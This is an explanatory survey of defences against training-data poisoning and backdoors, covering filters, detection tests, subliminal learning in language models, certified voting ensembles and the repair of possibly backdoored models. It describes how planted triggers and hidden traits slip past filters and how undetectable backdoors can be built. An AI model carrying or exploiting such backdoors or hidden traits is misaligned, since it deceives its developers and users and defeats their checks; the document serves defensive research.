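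A backdoor's trigger predicts the label on its own, so training tends to strengthen the network's response to it. The planted examples then stand out in the network's representations, even if they don't stand out in the pixels. Tran and colleagues' detection method failed when they ran it directly on the pixels.

The tests added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class. Each added image contained a coloured pixel or small shape as the trigger. Before filtering, the trigger worked on 74% to 99.9% of test images in the main results. After filtering, its success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, 57 of 250 planted images survived, but the trigger worked only 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. However, to remove 250 planted images from an unknown class, the method deletes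 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are genuine.

The deletion works if the planted and genuine examples of a class are far enough apart. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if their averages are at least σ√(6/ε) apart, where ε is the planted share of the class and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. For ε = 5%, that distance is about 11σ. A planted group that far away adds about 5.7σ² to the variance along the line between the averages, which is much more than the variance within either group. The direction of greatest variance therefore roughly follows that line, and the planted examples lie furthest out along it.

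A planted group only 3σ away would add about 0.43σ² to the variance in that direction, and the greatest variance could easily lie in some other direction. This would hardly matter for estimating an average, which such a group moves by only 0.15σ. But a backdoor works as long as the network learns that the trigger goes with the label, and the lemma doesn't rule out that it learns this while the representations stay close together.

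*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) cites attacks that succeed in this way, designed by people who knew the defence. In the paper's own tests of eight backdoors on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures worked well against some and failed against three. In one failure, the network correctly classified 13% of triggered images without any defence and 14% with it, compared with 85% of clean images.

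### Comparing suspect data with clean data

The proof by Esfandiari and colleagues that effective backdoors are always detectable depends on how they define an attack. The adversary picks some examples and changes their inputs and labels by a fixed rule, for instance by adding a patch to an image and labeling it "airliner". Both steps may involve chance. They define effectiveness using conformal prediction, a method that lists the plausible labels for an input.

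Conformal prediction scores how odd a labelled example looks, given a dataset. The p-value of a label for a new input is the share of examples, including the new one, that look at least as odd as the new input does with that label. The prediction set contains every label with a p-value above a threshold r, say 5%. If the dataset and the new example are exchangeable, the set leaves out the true label at most 5% of the time.

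An attack is effective on a picture of a military jet if two conditions hold once the picture carries the trigger:

- Judged by the clean data, "airliner" is implausible. Its p-value is below r and below the p-value of "jet".
- Judged by the poisoned data, "airliner" is the only plausible label. Its p-value is above r, and no other label's is.

The conformal separability test computes both prediction sets for an input and raises an alarm if they have no label in common. An effective attack always triggers the alarm, because "airliner" is the only label in one set and is missing from the other. If both datasets are clean, exchangeability ensures that each set leaves out the true label of an ordinary input at most 5% of the time. False alarms therefore occur on at most 10% of ordinary inputs, or 9.75% if the datasets are independent.

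The proof is short because the definition does most of the work. An attack counts as effective only if the clean data and the suspect data give confidently different answers on a triggered input, and the test checks for exactly this difference. To run it, the defender needs a clean dataset and an input with the trigger. In the experiments, the clean dataset was the whole training set before poisoning, and the test examined 500 triggered images and 500 clean ones. These are the results for CIFAR-10 at a threshold of 5%, with fresh random images poisoned in each pass through the data:

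| Share of images poisoned | Success rate of the trigger | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The test also did well against Witches' Brew, a targeted attack that uses no trigger and alters images only slightly. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 training runs, and the test had a miss rate of 9% and a false alarm rate of 3%.

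These error rates are far better than the formal guarantee, which is only that detection beats guessing. The theorem shows that, under an effective attack, the two prediction sets both contain the true label less often than they would for independent clean datasets, where the rate is at least 90.25% at a threshold of 5%, but it doesn't show how much less often. Such a guarantee is nearly useless for judging a whole dataset, because the defender gets only one decision per dataset and can't average out the errors. A slight advantage on single inputs would be more useful, since many weak decisions can add up, but without a minimum size for that advantage, nobody can say how many inputs would be enough.

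The test's need for clean data is a more practical limit. A defender with a complete clean training set could just train on it, so the test makes more sense for someone who has an old, trusted version of a dataset and wants to check a newer one. Esfandiari and colleagues say they don't know how much clean data the test needs, and they leave open whether poisoned examples could have the same distribution as clean ones.

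### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Networks trained on the altered collection tended to classify pictures of other things as cats when a hat was added. The pasted hats were only roughly realistic, but a careful editor could do better, and some real cats wear hats. If the altered collection looks just as it would had photographers taken more pictures of cats in hats, no detector that examines only the collection can distinguish the two cases. This is the two-worlds argument applied to a trigger instead of an average, though Khaddaj and colleagues support it with examples and don't state it as a theorem.

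An adversary may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can be enough to make a network trained on unmodified ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, adding antlers to a picture from another class makes a network more likely to classify it as "deer".

The two papers are consistent because they make different assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues give the detector only the suspect file, with no description of clean data, while Esfandiari and colleagues also give it a clean file. If the clean file has few cats in hats, the clean data supports labeling a dog in a hat as a dog, while the suspect data supports labeling it as a cat, so the separability test raises an alarm. The tennis ball doesn't set off the test because the two datasets are the same, and it doesn't count as an effective attack because "tennis ball" was already plausible on the clean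 data.

Even with a clean file, an alarm shows only that the new data have changed the answer, so a thousand genuine photographs of cats wearing hats could also trigger it.

A filter without clean reference data has to assume something about the attack, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how the usual assumptions fail. Some filters look for small triggers, but a trigger can be a large object, such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples never improve accuracy on clean images, but correctly labeled ones may.

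Their own filter relies on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one more example with that feature to the training set improves a network's performance on such examples. A rare breed of dog is a strong feature, because a few pictures of it help a lot, while grass is a weak one. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would itself make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

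The researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 to estimate how much each training image affected the network's answer on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly support one another, and deleted the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups (20% in one case). Across the eight attacks, accuracy on triggered images was between 11% and 76% before the deletion and between 83% and 85% after it. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two or three percentage points.

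The assumption failed at first for one attack, which poisoned 5% of the images. A random half of the data still contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was zero. Training on random 30% samples fixed this, but a defender who didn't know which images were poisoned might never have noticed the problem. The method also deletes a fixed share of any dataset, so it doesn't reveal whether anyone has tampered with the data.

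### Starting from a few verified examples

A defender who has neither a full clean dataset nor a reliable assumption about the attack may still have a few examples that someone has checked. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start with 22 verified images from CIFAR-10, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Their filter works as follows:

1. A network trained on a separate collection of images converts each image in the suspect file into a list of numbers.
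2. The filter compares each image with the 22 verified ones and computes the share of poisoned images among them, giving more weight to the more similar ones.
3. It deletes the image if this weighted share is at least one half.

The filter has no settings that depend on the 22 images, which are too few to train a classifier on. But when Han and colleagues picked the clean images at random instead of taking two from each class, the filter deleted several times as many genuine images.

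The filter was tested against three targeted attacks that plant 500 slightly altered images with correct labels. On average, it found at least 480 of the 500 while deleting no more than 2% of the file, and the attacks then succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. In one of these tests, a competing filter reduced the attack's success just as much but deleted 40% of the file. The filter was less effective against backdoors. Four kinds that had worked on 90% to 94% of triggered images still worked on 13% to 46% of them after filtering. On Tiny ImageNet, the filter found only about half of the 250 planted images, but this reduced the attack's success from six trials in 20 to two.

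SAGE helps find the rest of the poisoned images once someone has found two. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of images altered as subtly as these, so the two verified examples would have to come from a slower forensic investigation. By then, the defender already knows that an attack took place.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters pairs of images and texts without any verified examples. Its argument resembles the one behind the minor-or-detectable guarantee. A small number of poisoned pairs can redirect a model only if they all push it the same way, and such pairs are likely to share visible patterns, such as one phrase attached to many unrelated images. TraceGuard ranks the pairs by six such signs and mostly deletes those that rank high on several. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed on average 98.4% of the poisoned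 pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the set-ups, the measured effect of the attack after training was at most 1%.

No theorem guarantees that influence leads to visible patterns. The experiments support this prediction, but it failed for some attacks designed with full knowledge of the filter. TraceGuard also deletes pairs from unpoisoned files, so a deletion isn't evidence of tampering.

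### Weak evidence can detect tampering without removing it

A filter has to classify each example separately, while a detector can combine weak evidence from all of them. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of clean items and 25% of tampered ones, and a supplier delivers 10,000 items, all tampered with. A clean delivery of that size would produce about 2,000 flags, with a standard deviation of 40. This one produces about 2,500, which is over 12 standard deviations higher, so the defender can be practically certain that something is wrong. But deleting the flagged items leaves about 7,500 tampered ones, and running the classifier again doesn't help because it has already passed all of them.

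Detection becomes much harder if the tampered items are mixed with clean ones. The 10,000 tampered items still add 500 flags when mixed with 990,000 clean ones, but the standard deviation of the total number of flags is 400, so the excess could easily be due to chance. Deleting the flagged items would reduce the tampered share only from 1% to 0.94%.

Detection also requires knowing how often the classifier flags clean items. An estimate from 10,000 trusted items would be precise enough to detect the delivery in which every item was tampered with.

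The harm from the remaining 7,500 items depends on the attack. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Esfandiari and colleagues, cutting the share of poisoned images from 0.1% to 0.01% lowered the trigger's success rate only from 99.8% to 97.6%, so removing a quarter of the poisoned images would have made almost no difference.

### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, shows how little a filter may achieve when the evidence in each example is weak. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which has these steps:

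1. An instruction tells a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining answers without seeing the instruction.
5. The experimenters ask the student about its favourite animal.

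The student names cats more often after training, although the data never mention an animal. In one test with wolves, the share of answers that named a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50%. The filter had worked as intended, since every answer it passed was an ordinary list of numbers.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this can happen. Kitkana and Arora (2026) explain in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that the theorem assumes the teacher and the student start from the same or very nearly the same parameters, and that training is a single small step. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a version of the result for networks with spare outputs in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*.

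Let the teacher move its parameters by a small amount Δ as it acquires a trait. On some unrelated input, its outputs change by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to the parameters. The student then takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Because it started from the same parameters, this step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the step size. The inner product of the two moves shows whether they point the same way:

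Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the unrelated input is. If the teacher took a gradient step towards some goal, a small enough step by the student doesn't take it further from that goal, apart from second-order effects.

Suppose a model has two parameters, its output on the unrelated input is their sum, and the trait depends only on the first. The teacher and the student both start at (0, 0), and the teacher moves to (1, 0), so its output is 1. With a step size of 0.5, the student moves to (0.5, 0.5), which matches the teacher's output and gives the student half of the trait. A student that started at (0, 3) would have an output of 3, and the same rule would move it to (−1, 2). That also matches the teacher's output, but the first parameter has moved away from the teacher's, so the guarantee about the student's direction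 depends on the shared starting point.

The theorem covers only the first step of training, but real training takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that later steps may stop moving the student towards the teacher, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora tested this with a network that had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to recognise digits using the first ten. The student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Averaged over 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing.

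The student's steps were almost at right angles to the steps that would have taught it digits directly. The cosine between them averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed in the digit-teaching direction, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. As with the extra flags, a tiny bias in each step added up to a large effect because it was usually in the same direction.

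The theorem explains the language-model results less well. Nief and colleagues found the effect with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters fixed, but the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same for three models. It also reports that plain gradient descent, the kind of step the theorem describes, reached a similarly low training loss without passing on the trait. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the direction of the effect but no minimum size. The effect also depends on context. In the test with wolves, the share fell from 50% to 13% when Nief and colleagues left out the standing instruction that the student had seen in training.

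Other poisoned text may be less fragile. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) reports a dataset that survived all 11 data-level defences tested.

A dataset can pass filtering and still be detectable as a whole. If lists from the cat-loving teacher had the same distribution as lists from the ordinary model, students trained on either would behave alike. Suppose students show the trait after training on 90% of the teacher's datasets, but on only 10% of ordinary ones. By the alarm-rate bound, the total variation distance between the two kinds of dataset is then at least 0.8, even if no single list looks unusual. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found a small difference between the two kinds of list in their training gradients. Averaged over 1,024 prompts, gradients from the teacher's lists pointed slightly more towards the trait than gradients from ordinary lists.

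That measurement required knowing the trait. The most direct test, training a student model on the suspect dataset and asking it about its favourite animal, requires knowing it too. A defender who doesn't know the trait doesn't know what to ask, and to reveal a backdoor, the question would also have to contain the trigger.

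## Limiting harm without detecting it

A defender can limit the harm from tampering without knowing whether any took place. One way is to train many models on separate parts of the data, so that each tampered example affects only one of them. Another is to take a trained model that may contain a backdoor and work out the answer to each query from the model's outputs on inputs that the adversary could not predict.

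### Voting ensembles

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a learner that works as follows:

1. A hash function computes a number from each training example, and this number decides which of k parts the example goes into.
2. The learner sorts the examples in each part and trains one model on each, with a fixed random seed.
3. For a new input, the learner collects the answers of all k models and returns the most common one.

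The hash depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing an example affects only one part, and at most one of the k answers can change. Because of the sorting, reordering the file has no effect.

Suppose 70 of 101 models classify a message as spam and 31 classify it as legitimate. Adding or removing one training example can switch at most one model, which cuts the lead of 39 by two. After 19 such changes the split is at worst 51 to 50, so the answer is still "spam", but a twentieth could reverse it. Rewriting an example counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one model's part of the training data and the new version may appear in another's. The guarantee therefore covers up to nine rewritten examples.

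The defender can compute this certificate from the file as received. If at most 19 changes separate that file from the clean one, the clean file would also have led to "spam". Unlike most filters for poisoned data, this method needs no clean examples and no assumption about the source. It covers backdoors even when the defender doesn't know the trigger, as long as models trained on clean data would have classified the triggered input correctly. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, whereas those of robustly-reliable learners do.

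### What voting costs

Each model learns from only a small part of the data, which makes it less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10:

| Training images | Parts | Accuracy without tampering | Changes certified for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
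| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

Digits are easy enough to classify that the majority vote of 3,000 models is still accurate, even though each model is trained on about 20 images and is right only half the time. On CIFAR-10, a single network trained on all the images can exceed 90% accuracy. Splitting the data into 50 parts lowers accuracy by about 20 points and gives a certificate that covers nine changes, or 0.018% of the file. With k parts, the largest possible certificate is k/2, so more parts raise that limit, but on CIFAR-10 they also make the models disagree so much that the typical lead in votes shrinks.

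The loss of accuracy is greater on harder tasks. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 classes. One network was right 52.5% of the time, three voting networks 35.9%, and sixteen 18.3%. Even a unanimous vote of sixteen certifies a prediction against no more than eight changes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports a similar problem for data made up of linked items, where an adversary may tamper with both labels and links. Both are so sparse that the data can be split into only about ten parts, which gives hardly any useful certificates against even one change.

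Voting works better when each model knows a lot before it sees the untrusted data. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, fine-tuned 500 copies of a small language model to choose the right software tool for a request, each on 100 of 50,000 examples. The ensemble chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For half of the test requests, an adversary would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5%, to make the ensemble choose a different tool. Running all 500 copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model, though enough processors in parallel would remove the delay. The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies share the same original model, so tampering with that model's training data could affect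 every vote.

Longer texts are harder to certify because changing one token (a word or part of a word) can alter everything after it. In a test with 20 models, Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee an average of about the first six tokens of a reply when one training example was changed, but less than one token when nine were changed. Voting worked much better against an actual attack than these guarantees suggest. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack's success rate was as high as 49% on a single model but always below 6% on the ensemble.

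### Larger certificates from the same data

A simple majority vote counts only each model's top choice and ignores the scores it gives the other classes. Suppose 41 of 101 models classify a picture as a cat, 30 as a dog and 30 as various other animals. The lead of 11 guarantees that "cat" still wins if any five models change their votes. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading classes, based on the scores it gives them. If 25 of the 30 remaining models prefer "cat", the result is 66 to 35, which withstands 15 changes. An adversary may instead try to change which classes reach the second round, so the certified number is the smaller of the numbers of changes that the two rounds can withstand. On CIFAR-10, the method raised the share of images with a correct, certified answer by up to 4.7 percentage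 points.

Much larger certificates are possible if the adversary can change only labels. Every model can then learn image features from all the images, and needs its own part of the data only for the labels. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, twice the 44.5% in the table, and certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels.

These certificates still assume that one changed label can switch a model's answer, which is often far too pessimistic. Suppose 11 models split 8 to 3. Reversing the result requires switching three models, so counting votes certifies the answer against only two changed labels. But if switching any model takes at least 40 changed labels, reversing the result takes at least 120. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*,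 calculate how many changed labels it takes to switch a model when the networks are extremely wide. In the simplest case, with two classes and training that strongly limits the influence of each example, every training label adds a fixed amount to the score for a new image. The attack that needs the fewest flips starts with the labels that contribute most, so the defender can count how many flips are needed.

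With this method, ten networks on CIFAR-10 certified against a median of 219 changed labels, and 1,000 networks against only 173. Both are below the 392 from the earlier ensemble of 1,000 simpler classifiers, so splitting the data into fewer parts doesn't always give the best certificate. But in tests on several datasets, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. On CIFAR-10, some of a single model's answers were still certified against 1,000 changed labels, whereas a vote among 1,000 models can never certify against more than 500. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

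### How many changes any defence could cover

Even when the vote is unanimous, a vote of k models certifies a prediction against at most k/2 changes to the data, which is k/4 rewritten examples. To cover an adversary who rewrites 1% of the file, the learner therefore has to train each model on at most 25 examples, which is too few for most tasks.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggest that this limit applies to every defence. According to their conjecture, if the best learner needs n clean examples to answer accurately, no defence that receives N examples can tolerate more than about N/n tampered ones, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that with N/n tampered examples in the file, a random selection of n contains one on average. A voting ensemble with n examples in each part comes close to this limit, so tolerating more tampering would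 require learners that need less data. Better use of altered copies of the training images doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 without reducing accuracy.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simple tasks, but it seems to fail when labels are very noisy. Suppose 51% of the messages of a certain kind are spam, and a filter has to learn which label is more common. The majority label in a sample of about 4,100 messages is right 90% of the time. For a file of a million messages, N/n is then about 240, but an adversary would have to change about 10,000 labels to reverse the majority. This mismatch grows as the true share approaches one half, so no constant factor can correct for it. Splitting the file into 244 parts would be a poor defence here because it guarantees the result against at most 122 changes, while counting the whole file at once withstands thousands.

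### Repairing a finished model

A voting ensemble requires control over training, which a company that buys a finished model doesn't have. The supplier may also be the adversary. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. The paper compares limiting the harm from a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without finding them first.

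Their starting point is a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 96, arithmetic wraps around at 97, and the right answer for x is 5x. This function is linear, meaning that the answer for x + r is the sum of the answers for x and r. For x = 20 the right answer is 100, which wraps around to 3, but a backdoored model f gives 50. The defender never asks for f(20). Instead, it draws a random number r and computes

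f(x + r) − f(r).

With r = 40, the model gives f(60) = 9 and f(40) = 6, and the difference is 3, as it should be.

Whatever x the adversary picks, x + r is equally likely to be any of the 97 numbers, and so is r. If the model is wrong on 5% of inputs, each of the two queries has a 5% chance of a wrong answer, so the difference is wrong at most 10% of the time. The defender repeats this with 11 independent values of r and takes the majority answer, which is wrong at most about 0.03% of the time. This holds even if the supplier knows the method, as long as the supplier finalizes the model before the defender draws the random numbers.

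Random queries must cover the whole range of inputs. Randomised smoothing, a common defence against altered inputs, also combines a model's outputs on several inputs, but only inputs close to x. A supplier can defeat it by making the model wrong everywhere near x, which hardly affects the model's average accuracy.

With ordinary real numbers, adding r no longer works, because x + r may fall outside the range of valid inputs and its distribution depends on x. Goldwasser and colleagues pick two random points on a straight line through x, fit a line to the model's answers at those points, and use it to estimate the answer at x. They repeat this many times and take the median estimate. They choose the points so that each one, taken by itself, is spread evenly over the valid inputs. Picking the second point uniformly along the line would not spread it evenly. If the valid inputs form a ten-dimensional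 ball and x is its centre, half of such points would lie within half the radius of x, a region with about 0.1% of the ball's volume.

This method loses accuracy because extending the line also magnifies the model's ordinary errors. For inputs with d coordinates, the error is guaranteed to be at most 20d times the model's error on most inputs. With 100 coordinates, if a model is usually accurate to within 0.001, its repaired answers are guaranteed to be accurate only to within 2. A refined version makes the error grow more slowly with d and prevents the supplier from pushing answers systematically up or down, provided the noise in the true labels is benign. Similar methods work for polynomials, but their errors grow faster.

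### One answer or the whole model

These methods repair one answer at a time, so the defender has to keep using the suspect model and repeat the queries for every new input. For linear functions of real numbers, the number of queries per repair doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, d. The repair also needs no labelled examples, whereas learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of d examples.

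Repairing the whole model produces a new one that replaces it. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to do this for rules on yes-or-no features that combine a limited number of patterns, each with a substantial weight. A pattern here records whether an even or odd number of certain features are "yes". Shallow decision trees are rules of this kind, as are rules that depend on only a few features. The repair has two steps:

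1. The defender queries the suspect model to find its heavy patterns. If the model is accurate enough on average, every pattern in the true rule must carry at least half its usual minimum weight in the model, so the supplier can't hide any.
2. The defender estimates the weight of each pattern from trusted examples and builds a new model from these estimates.

The defender therefore uses the supplier's model only to decide where to look, and learns the weights from trusted data. For some of these rules, this is faster than learning from scratch.

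Both kinds of repair depend on the structure of the true function. They also require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with random labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues give a lower bound for repair in general, and a function with no structure shows why one must exist. Suppose the label of each input is independent of all the others. The repaired answer at x must not depend on the model's answer at x, because the supplier may have changed it. The model's answers elsewhere contain no information about the label of x, so only a trusted label for x can help. Repairing the whole model therefore takes as many trusted labels as learning the function from scratch.

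Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or writing text has the kind of structure these methods need. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

### Detection compared with repair

Repairing an answer can also expose a backdoor when it is used. In the example, the repaired answer for x = 20 is 3 but the model's own answer is 50, so the defender learns that the model is wrong for x = 20, even if no efficient test could have found that input in advance.

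In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) study when a defence by detection can be turned into a defence by mitigation, and the reverse. In their setting, an honest trainer publishes a model trained on clean data, and the adversary chooses only the batch of inputs sent to it. A defence by detection either raises an alarm or lets the model's answers stand. A defence by mitigation gives its own answers and may also raise an alarm. Both must meet the minor-or-detectable guarantee, applied to the batch of inputs instead of the training data.

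For classification, where each input has one right answer, either defence can be built from the other. A detector becomes a mitigator by returning the published model's answers together with the alarm. A detector can be built from a mitigator by comparing the mitigator's answers with the model's and raising an alarm if they differ too often. Suppose the model and the mitigator each normally get at most 2% of ordinary inputs wrong, and the alarm goes off when they differ on more than 4%, so ordinary batches rarely cause an alarm. If the model is wrong on more than 7% of a batch and there is no alarm, the mitigator must be wrong on more than 3%, which its guarantee makes unlikely.

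The comparison fails for generation, where an input can have many valid answers. Two good summaries of an article usually differ, so a detector of this kind would raise an alarm on almost everything. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that other detectors can fail too, by constructing a generation task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

Each input in this task has a difficulty level. A valid answer to an input of level k is another input of level k + √k or higher, and producing one takes about k training examples. The adversary starts with an easy input and feeds each of the model's answers back to the model as the next input until the model fails. It then encrypts the hard input it has found. Half of all ordinary inputs are encrypted too, so a detector can't tell that this one is unusually hard or that the model's answer to it is invalid.

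A mitigator doesn't need to know how hard the input is. If the model was trained on 10,000 examples, the hardest input the adversary can extract from it has a level of about 10,100. With a few hundred fresh examples, the mitigator can build a slightly stronger model that answers every input up to that level. In general, if the original training used K examples, the mitigator needs on the order of √K more, provided the adversary has far fewer than K. Detection remains impossible even if the detector has many more examples than the trainer and the adversary has only a few.

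The proof assumes that three cryptographic tools exist:

- Strongly unforgeable signatures serve as the training examples, so nobody can make new ones.
- Short zero-knowledge proofs show how many signatures someone has without revealing them, which sets the level of an input.
- Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption hides the level while still allowing the model to compute an answer.

The task is artificial, and no comparable separation is known for an ordinary task such as writing summaries. The equivalence for classification also assumes that the trainer is honest. Gluch and Goldwasser leave open whether it still holds when the trainer may have planted a backdoor.
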